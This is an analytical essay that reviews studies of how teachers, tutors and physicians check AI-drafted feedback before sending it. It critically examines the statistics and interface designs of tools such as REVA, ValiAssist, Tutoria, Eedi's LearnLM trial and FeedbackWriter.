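
There is little direct evidence about teachers, so the best measurements of this kind of review come from studies of doctors. These are only an analogy, since a doctor's reply to a patient has a different purpose from a comment on homework, but in both cases an expert has to make sure a fluent draft is right before a layperson reads it.

In an experiment that Biro and colleagues published in 2025, 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area each reviewed AI-written replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the replies contained errors. The researchers checked whether the physicians' edits removed the errors before the replies were "sent", according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The trade magazine Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply that still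 contained an error. According to a summary by Epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the physicians dealt with the errors insufficiently, apparently depending on the error.

If so, only five to seven of the 20 physicians, or 25% to 35%, fully repaired any given error. The figure of a quarter to a third mentioned earlier appears to come from the same experiment, so this isn't a second result. At that rate, almost anyone who reviews four faulty drafts will let at least one error through. "Insufficiently" covers both physicians who missed the error and those who changed something but left the error in place, so the figure measures complete repair, not detection. More than a fifth of the replies contained an error, about three times the rate in the Munich mock exam.

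Human review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a literature review on software that drafts clinical notes from speech, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in the notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

The two results may differ partly because of what the reviewer already knows. Someone who was at the appointment can compare the note with what they remember, and a word that the software transcribed incorrectly often looks wrong. A physician who reads a polished reply to a patient's question has to work out the right answer independently. Clinicians in one simulation also spent an average of four and a half minutes editing each note, far longer than the programming instructors could have spent on a message.

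Teachers may or may not have judged a student's work before they see the model's feedback. The economics assistants had already graded the essays when they saw GPT-4o's comments, so they could compare the comments with their own judgments. The programming instructors mostly saw the student's code and the model's account of it at the same time. If this explains the difference in medicine, teachers should catch more errors when they mark the work before seeing the draft, but they would then lose much of the time the draft was meant to save.

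## Laboratory comparisons of review interfaces

Teachers who mark the work before reading the drafts could recover some of that time if the interface let them apply one careful check to several students' drafts. Tang and colleagues built REVA for this purpose after seeing the 20 instructors in the SPHERE study make the same kinds of edits to similar drafts. An instructor who later tested REVA said that repeatedly telling students about a missing return statement felt like being "a broken record".

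### How REVA works

In REVA, a language model drafts feedback for every incorrect submission, using a template that the instructor sets up once.

1. The instructor notices that a student's loop starts at 1, highlights that line and clicks "Add Filter". The model turns the highlighted code into a short description, such as "loop skips the first item".
2. REVA looks for the same problem in the remaining submissions, moves the matching ones up the queue and highlights the relevant lines in each.
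3. The instructor sees that the draft never mentions the empty list, selects the line that divides by the length of the list, and has the model add the issue. The new version appears with added and deleted words marked, and the instructor accepts or dismisses it.
4. If the instructor accepts, REVA works out what the edit was for, what kind of code it applies to and what kind of draft needs it. It then proposes a similar edit for each waiting draft that fits, and moves those drafts up the queue too.

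A copied edit changes a student's feedback only if the instructor accepts it for that student.

The reordering is based on psychological research that found people were slower and less accurate when they switched between tasks. An instructor who has just worked out why one student's loop skips an item can quickly recognise the same problem in the next submission, but has to start again if that submission is missing a return statement instead.

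### The test with 12 instructors

Twelve instructors used both REVA and a reduced version of it for 20 minutes each, in varying order. The reduced version had ready-made filters and the same tools for editing a single draft, but instructors couldn't create their own filters, and it didn't copy their edits to other drafts. Tang and colleagues asked for 30 validated messages per session, meaning messages the instructor had checked and was willing to send. They collected 475 and scored 89 of them.

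| Average | Reduced version | REVA |
|---|---|---|
| Messages validated per instructor | 18.9 | 20.7 |
| Revisions per instructor | 26 | 44 |
| Seconds per message | 89 | 80 |
| Seconds before the first action on a message | 30 | 19 |
| Recall of student misconceptions | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| Precision of student misconceptions | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Quality, from −1 to 1 | 0.04 | 0.34 |

Recall is the share of the student's misconceptions that the message mentions. Precision is the share of the misconceptions it mentions that the student really has. The averaging function skips the first number and crashes on an empty list. Four possible messages about it would score as follows.

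| Message | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| "Your loop stops one item too early." | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| "Your loop starts one item too late." | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| "Your loop stops one item too early, and an empty list crashes your function." | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| "Your loop starts one item too late, and an empty list crashes your function." | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The second and third messages are partial repairs of the first. They have the same recall, but only the third still contains a false statement.

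The most informative result is probably the recall of 0.55 with the reduced version. Instructors had approved each message with the student's code beside it, yet the messages left out nearly half of the students' misconceptions. Some omissions may have been deliberate, but the same instructors covered far more misconceptions when REVA proposed the additions, so they evidently didn't object to longer lists of problems.

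Many of the extra "misconceptions" behind the precision of 0.71 were probably harmless, such as advice about something the student had not got wrong. Two researchers scored each message −1 if incorrect, 0 if shallow and 1 if comprehensive. The published averages and standard deviations fit 3 incorrect, 37 shallow and 5 comprehensive messages out of 45 with the reduced version, and no incorrect, 29 shallow and 15 comprehensive messages out of 44 with REVA. If only three messages in 45 were incorrect, it is unlikely that 29% of the problems mentioned were false.

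On this reconstruction, REVA mostly helped instructors turn shallow feedback into comprehensive feedback, though about two thirds of the messages they validated with REVA were still shallow. Incorrect messages were rare with either version, so the test provides little evidence on whether REVA helps people catch false statements.

### How far to trust the comparison

Both versions drafted the feedback the same way, so the difference in quality must have come from the review. This comparison therefore tests reviewing better than the SPHERE study, where the structured interface also changed the drafts.

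However, Tang and colleagues did not score the drafts before review, so readers cannot tell from the published results how much the instructors improved them. If the drafts already had a recall of 0.55, instructors using the reduced version added nothing overall. If the drafts started at 0.30, those instructors found more than a third of what the drafts had missed.

The p-values also look too small. Treating the 89 messages as independent reproduces the published value for quality, 0.003, so the researchers apparently pooled messages from all 12 instructors. But a careful instructor tends to produce several good messages, and REVA can copy one good edit into many drafts, so each extra message adds less information than the calculation assumes. Averaging each instructor's scores first and comparing the 12 pairs of averages would have been safer. The difference in recall is large enough that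 it would probably remain significant under that analysis, but the difference in quality might not.

Tang and colleagues don't report a significance test for the time saved, and the nine-second saving is small compared with a standard deviation of about a minute. Dividing 20 minutes by the number of messages gives only 58 seconds each with REVA and 63 without, so the published averages probably weight slow and fast instructors equally. The count of 44 revisions seems to include copied edits that instructors merely accepted, so it may not equal the number of faults they found.

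Instructors also took their first action on a new message 11 seconds sooner with REVA. Tang and colleagues treat this as a sign that switching between students took less effort. It could also mean that instructors read less before acting, since they could often click on a proposed edit.

The interviews provide some support for this. One instructor liked not having to "go through each code entirely to see those errors". Others used the copied edits to locate possible problems instead of assessing each submission from scratch. This works well for common mistakes, but when a student forgot the empty list and also made an unusual mistake, the instructor may accept the familiar edit and miss the unusual one.

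### When a copied edit is wrong

A reviewer who misunderstands the exercise will probably make the same mistake in every draft, with or without REVA. But if a reviewer editing by hand accidentally types "last" instead of "first", only one student reads the wrong word. REVA could propose the sentence containing that error for thirty students. The reviewer would then have thirty chances to notice it, but only by reading the copies more carefully than the original.

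A correct edit can also be copied into the wrong draft. If a student's code already handles the empty list, a copied warning about it adds a false statement to feedback that may have been accurate.

Tang and colleagues later measured this kind of matching in ValiAssist, which turns an instructor's edit into a written rule, such as "when the feedback contains a full solution, remove it". Two annotators made 40 edits, and for each one they judged whether six other messages needed the same change. ValiAssist's selections matched the annotators' judgments in 68% of the 240 cases. Of the messages it selected, 28% did not need the change, and it missed 31% of those that did. ValiAssist ran on GPT-4o, and a 2026 model would probably match better. But the annotators made sure that every set of six included some messages that needed the change and some that didn't. In a class where few drafts needed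 the change, false matches would make up a larger share of the messages selected.

Unlike REVA, ValiAssist lets the instructor read and correct the rule. Sixteen instructors compared it with a version that stored rules as ordinary sentences. In one task, they had four minutes to repair each of two faulty rules. On new messages, the repaired rules gave the right answer 77% of the time with ValiAssist and 32% with ordinary sentences. Feedback that instructors had validated with ValiAssist met 91% of their own rules, compared with 57% for the other version.

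Those percentages measure whether the feedback did what the instructor wanted, so an instructor with a mistaken rule could score 100%. The 57% is still worrying, because instructors had marked these messages as finished. One instructor wrote five rules in the plain version, never went back to them, and kept accepting revisions that broke most of them.

### Colours that look like a verdict

Many interfaces use colour to show reviewers where to look. Experience with MathAIde, an app for primary school mathematics in Brazil, suggests that colour can also steer their attention away from parts of the work. The teacher photographs a pupil's handwritten calculation, and the app reads it and decides whether the answer is right. The app recognises handwriting and doesn't use a language model to write feedback, but it often misreads digits, so the teacher similarly has to check its output.

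In *A Mixed User-Centered Approach to Enable Augmented Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, Guerino, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025) followed three teachers who used a tutoring app with 49 pupils. The app used green to show answers it had graded as correct. One teacher, working quickly, did not always open the details, and explained, "As some were green, I trusted that the student had gotten it right." The same teacher wanted the app to use colour earlier in the process, to save time.

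Teachers corrected 139 of the 784 answers, changing 130 of them from "wrong" to "right". They may have checked the answers marked wrong and trusted those marked right. But the same pattern would be expected if they had checked everything, because misreading a digit usually makes a right answer look wrong and only rarely makes a wrong answer look right. Guerino and colleagues did not count the errors that teachers missed, and no group used the app without colours, so the finding rests on what teachers said in interviews.

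An instructor who tried an early version of ValiAssist described the same habit, saying of its result icons that "if it's green, I can have less attention to it". A green mark is especially risky in feedback review because it discourages the reviewer from checking messages that wrongly approve a student's work.

Tang and colleagues replaced the icons in the final version of ValiAssist. This version shows which parts of a rule a message matched and highlights the words responsible, so the instructor has something to check. The change seems sensible, but their experiment can't show that it helped, because the comparison version had highlights too.

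Evidence like this probably helps when checking it is quick. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if verifying the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. A highlighted line of code meets that condition when the draft feedback claims that a loop stops too early, because the reviewer can see from the line where the loop stops. Highlighting does not help when the draft fails to mention a problem, because there is no claim to link to a line.

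### Marking what the model changed

REVA marks added and deleted words when it proposes an edit. InkSync, the writing tool described in *Beyond the Chat* (2023), does the same with suggestions from GPT-4. In a first experiment, 52 people adapted sales emails for a travel agency. Those who could accept marked changes from a chatbot left slightly fewer language errors than those who had to copy its suggestions by hand, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment was not designed to test whether marking changes helps people catch false statements.

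In a second experiment, with 35 people, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to put subtle factual errors into about half of its suggestions. Every suggestion appeared as a marked change. Participants rejected only 23.4% of the false suggestions. They then did a similar task in which InkSync warned them whenever a suggestion contained new information and offered web searches to check it. This time they rejected 43.5% of the false suggestions.

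The improvement came from the warnings and searches combined, and perhaps partly from practice, since participants seem to have always done the task without warnings first. The button for verifying facts also hinted that some were false. Even so, more than half of the false suggestions got through. When another participant also audited the finished email, with all the AI's text highlighted, the two stages together caught 73%.

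A course could copy this by having a second person check a sample of approved messages. Marked changes draw the first reviewer's attention to what the model has just altered, but the fault may be in a sentence that it left unchanged. The experiment didn't test this limitation.

### Judging the work before seeing the draft

An interface can also hide the draft until the reviewer has recorded a judgement of the student's work. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people think when they might otherwise just agree. Nobody seems to have tested it on written feedback. In *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024), five experienced teachers and ten trainees scored 50 essays before they saw the AI's scores and explanations. All of them worked in this order, so the experiment can't show whether the order mattered.

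The closest comparison comes from veterinary medicine. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis first and could change it after seeing the AI's output. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw its output from the start agreed 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who judged first. Both groups spent about 190 seconds on each image.

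Judging first did not improve overall accuracy either. The radiologists were right about 91% of the time when they saw the AI's output from the start and 90% when they judged first, while the AI alone was right 94% of the time. Fogliato and colleagues also looked separately at findings on which experts seldom disagree. On these, the radiologists who judged first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and slightly less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%).

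Taken at face value, these figures mean that judging first would raise overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time. The differences could be due to chance, and reading X-rays is very different from reviewing feedback on homework. But a safeguard against wrong suggestions can fail to improve overall accuracy in this way when most suggestions are right. Judging first could still be worthwhile in feedback review, because missed errors usually do more harm than needless edits. It may also help reviewers catch omissions, which the X-ray experiment could not test because the AI gave a verdict on every finding.

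The radiologists who judged first revised only 70 of 10,560 judgements, and kept their own view in about 95% of the cases where the AI disagreed. Fogliato and colleagues also found that these radiologists rated the AI as less useful. Two of the economics assistants noticed rubric criteria they had overlooked when they read GPT-4o's comments. A teacher who rarely revised a first judgement would lose that benefit.

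Experts don't always keep to their first judgement, though. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists moved their earlier estimates towards the AI's, whether or not this made them more accurate, and the effect seemed stronger under time pressure. The results may differ because the pathologists gave a number and could settle somewhere in between, while the radiologists had to decide whether a finding was there. Reviewing feedback involves both kinds of judgement, since a reviewer has to decide whether there is a mistake and how serious it is.

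Results with other forcing functions are mixed. *AI Watchdog* describes them as more reliable than explanations at reducing automation bias in one-off decisions. But it also cites an experiment on psychiatric patients' risk of violence in which three forcing functions failed, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so a method that works in one setting may well fail in another.

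A quicker option might be to ask reviewers for only part of the judgement. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's top two answers to difficult questions did much better when the model was right but no better when it was wrong. People who instead answered smaller parts of a question, without seeing the model's answers, did not show this pattern. Before revealing the draft, a feedback tool could display a question such as "Which input would make this program fail?" Answering would take a teacher much less time than a full diagnosis, but nobody has tried this design on feedback.

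### Asking for a reason

Requiring reviewers to explain why they accept a draft has better experimental support than most of these ideas. When Tao and colleagues had students justify each decision about GPT-4.1's suggestions, the students accepted far fewer flawed suggestions and no fewer sound ones. Reviewers also don't have to diagnose the work before seeing what the model wrote, as they do when they judge first.

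*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to checking code written by AI, warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type meaningless text into a required text box. It also warns against adding a forcing function like this while keeping an impossible deadline, because reviewers may then have less time to think about the cases that matter most. The guide recommends asking for a reason tied to evidence, and only for high-risk changes. In a course, this could mean asking the reviewer to name the line of code or the sentence in the essay that supports the draft, but only when the draft tells a student that their work is correct. This is advice, not a tested result. An experiment could test it by planting drafts that wrongly call a student's work correct, to see whether reviewers who had to point to evidence still let them through after the fiftieth student.

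## Logs of everyday use: what teachers change before sending

Teachers in a laboratory know that researchers are studying how they review. A feedback platform that stores both the model's draft and the message the teacher sent can record reviewing in a more natural setting and on a larger scale. Borchers and colleagues analysed such records from Tutoria, covering 1,349 drafts about short, open-ended questions and the 117 teachers who reviewed them. The teachers sent 1,050 of the drafts (77.8%) without changes.

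### How much teachers differ

Half of the teachers edited fewer than 6% of their drafts, while the most active tenth edited about two-thirds. Borchers and colleagues report in their results that 60 teachers edited at least one draft, which leaves 57, or just under half, who never edited any. In their discussion, they write that more than half never did, which doesn't match that count.

Some of these 57 teachers may have approved everything out of habit, but many probably just had few drafts to review. Teachers reviewed an average of 11.5 drafts each, with a standard deviation of 39.6. A spread that wide requires at least one teacher to have reviewed roughly 145 drafts or more, so most of the others probably reviewed a handful. A teacher who edits 22% of drafts in the long run has a nearly 50% chance of leaving all of them unchanged when there are only three to review. Small numbers can also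 exaggerate the editing rates of the keenest editors, since a teacher can reach a rate of two-thirds by changing two drafts out of three.

The heaviest users also strongly affect the overall acceptance rate. One teacher reviewed 145 drafts. Without that teacher, the rate would be about 75% if they edited none of those drafts and 87% if they edited all of them.

### Shorter, but otherwise similar

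The drafts that teachers edited averaged 48 words before editing and 41 after. The drafts they left alone averaged 42, so editing brought the longer drafts down to about the usual length. Borchers and colleagues conclude that shortening is the most common edit. The averages fit this conclusion, although very heavy cuts to a minority of drafts could produce the same averages.

To see how much editing changed the meaning, the researchers scored the similarity of the texts before and after, using the same kind of measure as Du and colleagues. The average score was 0.88, where 1 would mean no change. They take this as a sign that most edits changed wording or structure more than content.

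Neither measure distinguishes correcting errors from shortening the text. In the invented draft about the averaging function, deleting the opening compliment would remove 14 words without correcting any errors. Replacing four words ("stops" with "starts", "early" with "late", "last" with "first" and "ends" with "begins") would correct its whole description of the loop and leave the word count unchanged.

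Borchers and colleagues also sorted messages by how much they explain. A "high-information" message explains the reasoning behind an answer, while a "corrective" one mainly tells the student what is right or wrong. Teachers had edited 28% of the drafts classed as high-information and 16% of those classed as corrective. The published figures give the type before and after editing for 177 of the edited drafts.

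| Type of message | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| High-information | 106 (59.9%) | 85 (48.0%) |
| Corrective | 71 (40.1%) | 77 (43.5%) |
| Praise or reproach, with little information | 0 | 13 (7.3%) |
| Other | 0 | 2 (1.1%) |

Borchers and colleagues describe this as a shift from detailed explanations towards concise corrections. But there were only six more corrective messages after editing, compared with 13 more that mainly praised or reproached the student. These are net changes, so more messages may have changed type than the figures show.

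A shorter message isn't necessarily worse. Teachers may know that a class has already covered the explanation, or that a student won't read four sentences. Borchers and colleagues note that long explanations can do too much of the student's thinking, but also that cutting an explanation may remove what the student needed to understand the correction. Nobody measured what the students did with the messages, so the records don't show whether shortening them helped or hurt more often.

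### When teachers overruled the draft

One researcher read the messages that teachers had simplified and picked out some in which they had done more than trim the text. In one, the draft began "Congratulations! You were correct in stating that", and the teacher replaced it with "That's a very generic and incomplete answer." If the teacher was right, this edit removed the kind of mistake that students find hardest to detect. The repair is only partial, because the student learns that the answer is incomplete but not what is missing.

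The edit may not have corrected the model's judgement, either. The model may have ignored the teacher's tag of "partially correct", or the teacher may have tagged the answer as correct and then changed their mind after reading the praise.

In other cases, the teacher had information that the model lacked. One teacher kept the verdict that an answer was correct but replaced the rest of the message with a warning about possible plagiarism. Borchers and colleagues count this as a move to praise or reproach, though the warning may have been what the student most needed to read. Another teacher received a draft in English and wrote a short correction in Brazilian Portuguese. A draft in the wrong language is easy to notice, so this edit is weak evidence that the teacher would notice a false statement.

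These cases show that some teachers do reject a draft's judgement. They don't show how often this happens, because the researcher was looking for interesting examples and did not count them.

### Predicting which drafts teachers will edit

Borchers and colleagues also trained three statistical models to predict from a draft's text whether the teacher would edit it. They judged the predictions by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen edited draft a higher score than a randomly chosen unedited one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

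The best model had an AUC of 0.75, so given one edited and one unedited draft, it would identify the edited one three times out of four. The 95% interval runs from 0.54 to 0.77, which means the true figure could be little better than guessing. The model classified 82% of drafts correctly, but predicting "unedited" every time would be correct for about 78% of the full set.

They suggest that a better version of the model could direct teachers to the drafts most likely to need revision. This would be a risky way to find errors, because the model learns from what teachers did. If a teacher missed a false statement, the model was trained on that draft as an example that needed no editing. It would therefore tend to miss the same errors that teachers miss, and might flag wordy explanations but not a short message that wrongly tells a student "your answer is correct".

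The model also had no access to the students' work. "Your loop stops one item too early" is false about the averaging function in the invented example, but would be true of a classmate's function that skipped the last number. No amount of data would let a model distinguish these two cases from the sentence alone.

Predicting edits could still save teachers some work. If teachers keep trimming long drafts, the system could write shorter ones. Teachers would then have less reason to edit, and the acceptance rate would probably rise even if the drafts contained as many errors as before.

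### What an unchanged draft can mean

The biggest limitation of the Tutoria data is that nobody scored the drafts for errors. A teacher who sent a draft unchanged may have checked it and found it sound, missed a fault, or noticed a fault and left it. Borchers and colleagues warn against treating acceptance as agreement or trust, since it may reflect time pressure or the effort of editing.

If 7% of the drafts were flawed, as in the Munich mock exam, that would be 94 drafts. All 94 could be among the 299 that teachers edited, and the review may then have worked perfectly. Or all 94 could be among the 1,050 that teachers sent unchanged, which would mean that 9% of those messages were flawed and the review caught nothing. The records are consistent with both extremes because they don't include any of the rates in the residual-error formula.

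Teachers differ in how often they edit, which weakly suggests that their edits don't always match the flaws in the drafts. If the drafts were about equally good for everyone, a teacher who edits two-thirds of them and one who edits none couldn't both be changing exactly the flawed ones. But the teachers set different questions, so the quality of the drafts may have varied, and many teachers reviewed only a few.

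Tagging the answers may have prevented some errors before the review began. A teacher must judge the student's work to tag it, and the model then explains that judgment instead of making its own. This should especially reduce approval of wrong answers, a serious weakness of the models that Yasir and colleagues tested on logic proofs. The model can still give a false reason for a correct judgment, and if the teacher chose the wrong tag, the model will probably write a justification for it. The 78% acceptance rate on Tutoria is therefore weak evidence about systems in which the model decides for itself whether an answer is right.

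Borchers and colleagues say their result echoes earlier evidence that educators often forward AI feedback with few changes. They cite *Empowering Instructors with AI* (Xavier, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025), which reports a controlled experiment with 65 university instructors on a platform that also combines tags with AI-written feedback. The two results may not be independent, because the articles share authors and the data that Borchers and colleagues pooled include a similar experiment with instructors. Some of the same reviews probably appear in both articles, so it's safer to count them as one source until the researchers clarify this. Including that experiment also means that part of the Tutoria data doesn't come from ordinary teaching.

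Xavier and colleagues report that AI drafts helped instructors give more detailed and personalised feedback in less time. That's compatible with teachers cutting detail from the drafts, because a shortened draft can contain more than a busy instructor would have written alone. In their summary of the results, they don't mention how many errors the instructors caught.

### Tutors in a live chat

A second set of records comes from Eedi, a school mathematics platform where students who get a question wrong can chat with a tutor. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) covers 3,617 messages drafted by LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, during a seven-week trial in five British schools. Seventeen tutors, all qualified teachers, reviewed every message before the student saw it. They were told to revise each draft until they would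 be happy to send it as their own.

The tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's drafts unchanged. This is close to the Tutoria figure, but a Tutoria draft is a complete comment, while a LearnLM draft is usually a line or two in a conversation, and a tutor who lets a clumsy line through can correct it in the next one. The University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them* (2026) reports that teaching assistants using FeedbackWriter agreed with about 88% of the AI's individual judgements. Because these percentages count different things, similar figures don't show that reviewers were equally careful.

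After the trial, the researchers classified the 926 edits by their apparent purpose. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, suggested labels, which researchers and tutors checked. The most common purpose, at 44.3%, was to change the pace of the conversation, usually to let a student move on after finding the right answer. Another 33.6% of edits clarified the message's facts or context, and 19.5% changed its tone, for instance by adding a personal touch.

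Tutors said they changed the pace because students got frustrated when LearnLM kept asking questions. One described a student's reaction as "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" LearnLM's prompt had allowed it to keep probing in case the student was guessing. That was a reasonable concern, because the questions were multiple choice with four options, and a student who had ruled out one wrong answer could guess the right one a third of the time. Some of these edits may have spared students pointless questions about a topic they understood, while others may have let students go before they understood it, and the edited text looks the same in both cases.

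### Five errors in 3,617 drafts

The LearnLM Team and Eedi report that only five drafts, or 0.1%, contained factual errors. They found these while classifying the tutors' edits, so they didn't count errors in drafts that tutors approved unchanged. The 0.1% is therefore a minimum for how often LearnLM was wrong, and we can't tell from it how many errors the tutors missed.

The true rate of factual errors may still have been low. Even if tutors caught only one in four, roughly as the physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment did, there would have been about 20 in total, or 0.6% of the drafts. LearnLM also had an easier task than most feedback systems. The platform gave it the correct answer with an explanation, the student's wrong answer and the misconception that usually leads to it, so it seldom had to diagnose the mistake.

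The number of errors here also depends on how an error is defined. The researchers classed about 310 edits as improving factual or contextual clarity but counted only five factual errors. In one clarity edit, the tutor replaced a question about what subtracting 0 from 20 meant "in this context" with "So how many students are in the class?" The draft contained no false statement, but a student who couldn't follow the question would have had trouble using it. If the researchers had counted advice a student can't use as an error, they would probably have found many more flawed drafts.

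Tutors fixed four of the five errors by changing nine characters or fewer. One LearnLM draft contained the question "So you're saying the highest common factor of 6 and 9 is 2?", and the tutor changed the 2 to a 3. Another draft gave the student's choice as "Certain" when it was "Impossible", and the tutor replaced the word. A third tutor deleted some Chinese characters from the middle of an English sentence.

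This is a problem for the trial's headline figure, that tutors approved 76.4% of drafts with "zero or minimal edits". A minimal edit changed one or two characters, compared with 59 in the typical edit, and nearly always removed or swapped an emoji. But the correction from 2 to 3 also changed a single character, so the 76.4% includes a draft in which a tutor fixed a mathematical error.

At least three of the five errors misrepresented something in the conversation, such as which answer the student had chosen. A tutor can check for this by looking a few lines up the screen. None of the five was a fluent but mistaken explanation of the mathematics, so the trial provides much less evidence on how well tutors catch those.

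### When drafts correct the reviewer

On Tutoria and Eedi, the draft is sent as written unless the reviewer changes it. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) describes university teaching assistants who wrote their final feedback with drafts to draw on. It compares the drafts with the final texts using ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. The score combines the share of the draft's words in that series with the share of the final text's words, and ranges from 0 for texts with no words in common to 1 for identical texts.

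The average score was 0.60, which the researchers interpret as a sign that assistants adapted the drafts instead of copying them. The average alone can't establish this, because it would also be 0.60 if assistants had copied half of the drafts word for word (a score of 1) and written the other half of their comments independently with a score of 0.2. Assistants could also adapt a draft without checking it, since people can rephrase a false statement as easily as a true one.

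For 3.9% of submissions in the same research, the assistants said they would have given a lower grade after seeing the draft, an effect that comparing texts can't reveal. In interviews, many said that drafts had helped them find student errors they had overlooked, especially in long or complicated work, much as two of the economics assistants had found.

So an assistant may leave a draft unchanged because it is better than their own first judgement, and a count of edits would miss that benefit. But the 3.9% is based only on the assistants' own reports. Without an independent check of those submissions, it could also include some where an assistant believed a convincing but false criticism and thought less of good work.

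### What a more useful log would contain

Some newer platforms record more of the review. *AICoFe* (2026) describes a system in which teachers compose feedback from drafts by three language models. For each message, the system shows how much text came from each model and how much the teacher changed it. Teachers can see from these records, for example, that they are editing less as the term goes on, but they can't tell from the records whether the drafts have improved or they have stopped reading closely.

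To find that out, somebody has to check at least a sample of the messages that teachers did not change. If experts compared a random 200 of Tutoria's 1,050 unchanged messages with the students' answers and found 14 flawed, the share of flawed messages among all 1,050 would probably be between 4% and 11%. They could also score a sample of the edited messages before and after editing, as Tang and colleagues did for SPHERE, ideally without knowing which versions the teacher had edited.

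## Trials in real courses

The trial of FeedbackWriter, the tool for commenting on student essays, comes closest to including such a check. The researchers logged what reviewers changed, had an expert independently assess a sample of essays, and measured what students did with the feedback. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* describes the trial, which ran from January to April 2025 in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan, where 11 teaching assistants commented on 1,366 essays by 354 students.

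### How FeedbackWriter works

The rubric for each assignment had about 35 items, such as explaining that both consumers and producers bear the burden of a tax. For each item, GPT-4o went through three steps, and the assistant could see and change the result of each.

1. It finds the sentences in which the student addresses the item, and FeedbackWriter highlights them in the essay.
2. It judges whether the student has satisfied the item. The verdict appears as a checkbox with a colour, and the assistant can flip it.
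3. It writes a comment, which is praise if the verdict is "satisfied" and a guiding question if it is "missing". A stock comment from earlier semesters appears beside it.

The box for the comment to the student starts empty. The assistant can insert either suggestion with a click, edit it, write something else or leave the box blank. If the assistant does nothing, no comment is sent, whereas on Tutoria or Eedi a false draft goes out if the reviewer approves it without reading it.

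The empty box gives less protection against omissions. If GPT-4o wrongly decides that a student has satisfied an item, the assistant sees a reassuring colour and an empty box, and has little reason to look again. The trial didn't include a version with the box already filled in, so the empty box's effect is unknown.

FeedbackWriter also depends heavily on its rubrics. The assistants knew from the course what the rubric item "perform a thorough welfare analysis" meant, but GPT-4o lacked that context. The researchers and instructors therefore rewrote the item to require students to explain why deadweight loss (the value lost when a market trades the wrong amount) exists and to mention that it is large. A course with vaguer rubrics might get much worse suggestions.

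### Better revisions, but no sign of more learning

For each of two assignments, students wrote an essay, received comments and handed in a revised version. For the first assignment, the researchers randomly chose which assistants would use FeedbackWriter and which would use a version without AI. Each assistant's whole section received the same kind of feedback. The two groups of assistants swapped for the second assignment.

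| Average | FeedbackWriter | Assistants alone |
|---|---|---|
| Score of first version | 47% | 50% |
| Score of revised version | 69% | 67% |
| Score on a quiz after the revision | 59% | 56% |
| Words of feedback per essay | 286 | 157 |
| Comments that were accurate | 97.6% | 96.0% |
| Comments that were specific enough to act on | 89.3% | 75.8% |
| Comments that guided without giving the answer | 92.6% | 82.3% |

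The researchers found that FeedbackWriter raised the score of the revised essay by five percentage points, or about two more rubric items out of 35, after adjusting for the first version and for differences between students, assistants and assignments. They report an effect size of half a standard deviation (d = 0.50), which they compare to moving a student from the 50th to the 70th percentile.

The percentile comparison seems generous. Scores on the revised essays had a standard deviation of 17 points, so a gain of five points is about 0.29 standard deviations. That would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. The figure of 0.50 presumably uses the smaller spread that remains after the adjustments.

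The result is also less certain than its p-value (below 0.001) suggests, because the researchers randomised the 11 assistants, not the 354 students. Their analysis allows for some assistants being better than others overall, but not for an assistant being particularly good at commenting on one of the two assignments, which could look like an effect of the software.

Besides offering AI suggestions, FeedbackWriter listed every rubric item on the screen, while assistants in the comparison group had to open a separate spreadsheet. One assistant said that having all the items there made them "less likely to miss" something. A checklist without any AI might have produced part of the improvement.

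Students could take a quiz for extra credit the day after handing in their revision, and their scores showed no benefit. The FeedbackWriter group's higher raw average is misleading because students scored about 35 points lower on the second assignment's quiz, and a larger share of the comparison group's results came from that quiz. That imbalance alone would produce a gap of about three points. The adjusted difference was 0.7 points in favour of assistants working alone, and could easily be due to chance.

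That adjustment held the quality of the revised essay constant, so it would hide any learning that better feedback produced by helping students revise. The hidden benefit would be tiny, because each extra point on the essay went with only 0.09 points on the quiz. A five-point improvement would add less than half a point.

The trial supports the claim that students revised better, but the University of Michigan's announcement makes the broader claim that AI can "improve learning outcomes" when it assists human graders. The researchers think a single revision gave students too little practice with each concept to affect the quiz.

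This version of FeedbackWriter didn't save time either. Assistants spent about as long on each essay as they did without AI, although they wrote nearly twice as many words. They spent much of that time checking the suggestions one by one.

### The pipeline that scored the essays

The same GPT-4o pipeline suggested the comments and scored the essays, so students who followed its hints may have written text that fit its scoring criteria. For example, one student's hint was a question about how to determine the efficient size of a tax. If a student responds with a weak sentence about efficient size, GPT-4o may mark the item as satisfied when an economist would not.

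The researchers made this choice because scores varied a lot between assistants, and the assistants' scores for first versions were only provisional. To check the pipeline, they had an expert judge all 35 items in each of 60 randomly chosen essays, a total of 2,100 judgements that took over 13 hours. The pipeline agreed with 84.6% of these judgements. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did about as well, at 85.8% and 85.7%.

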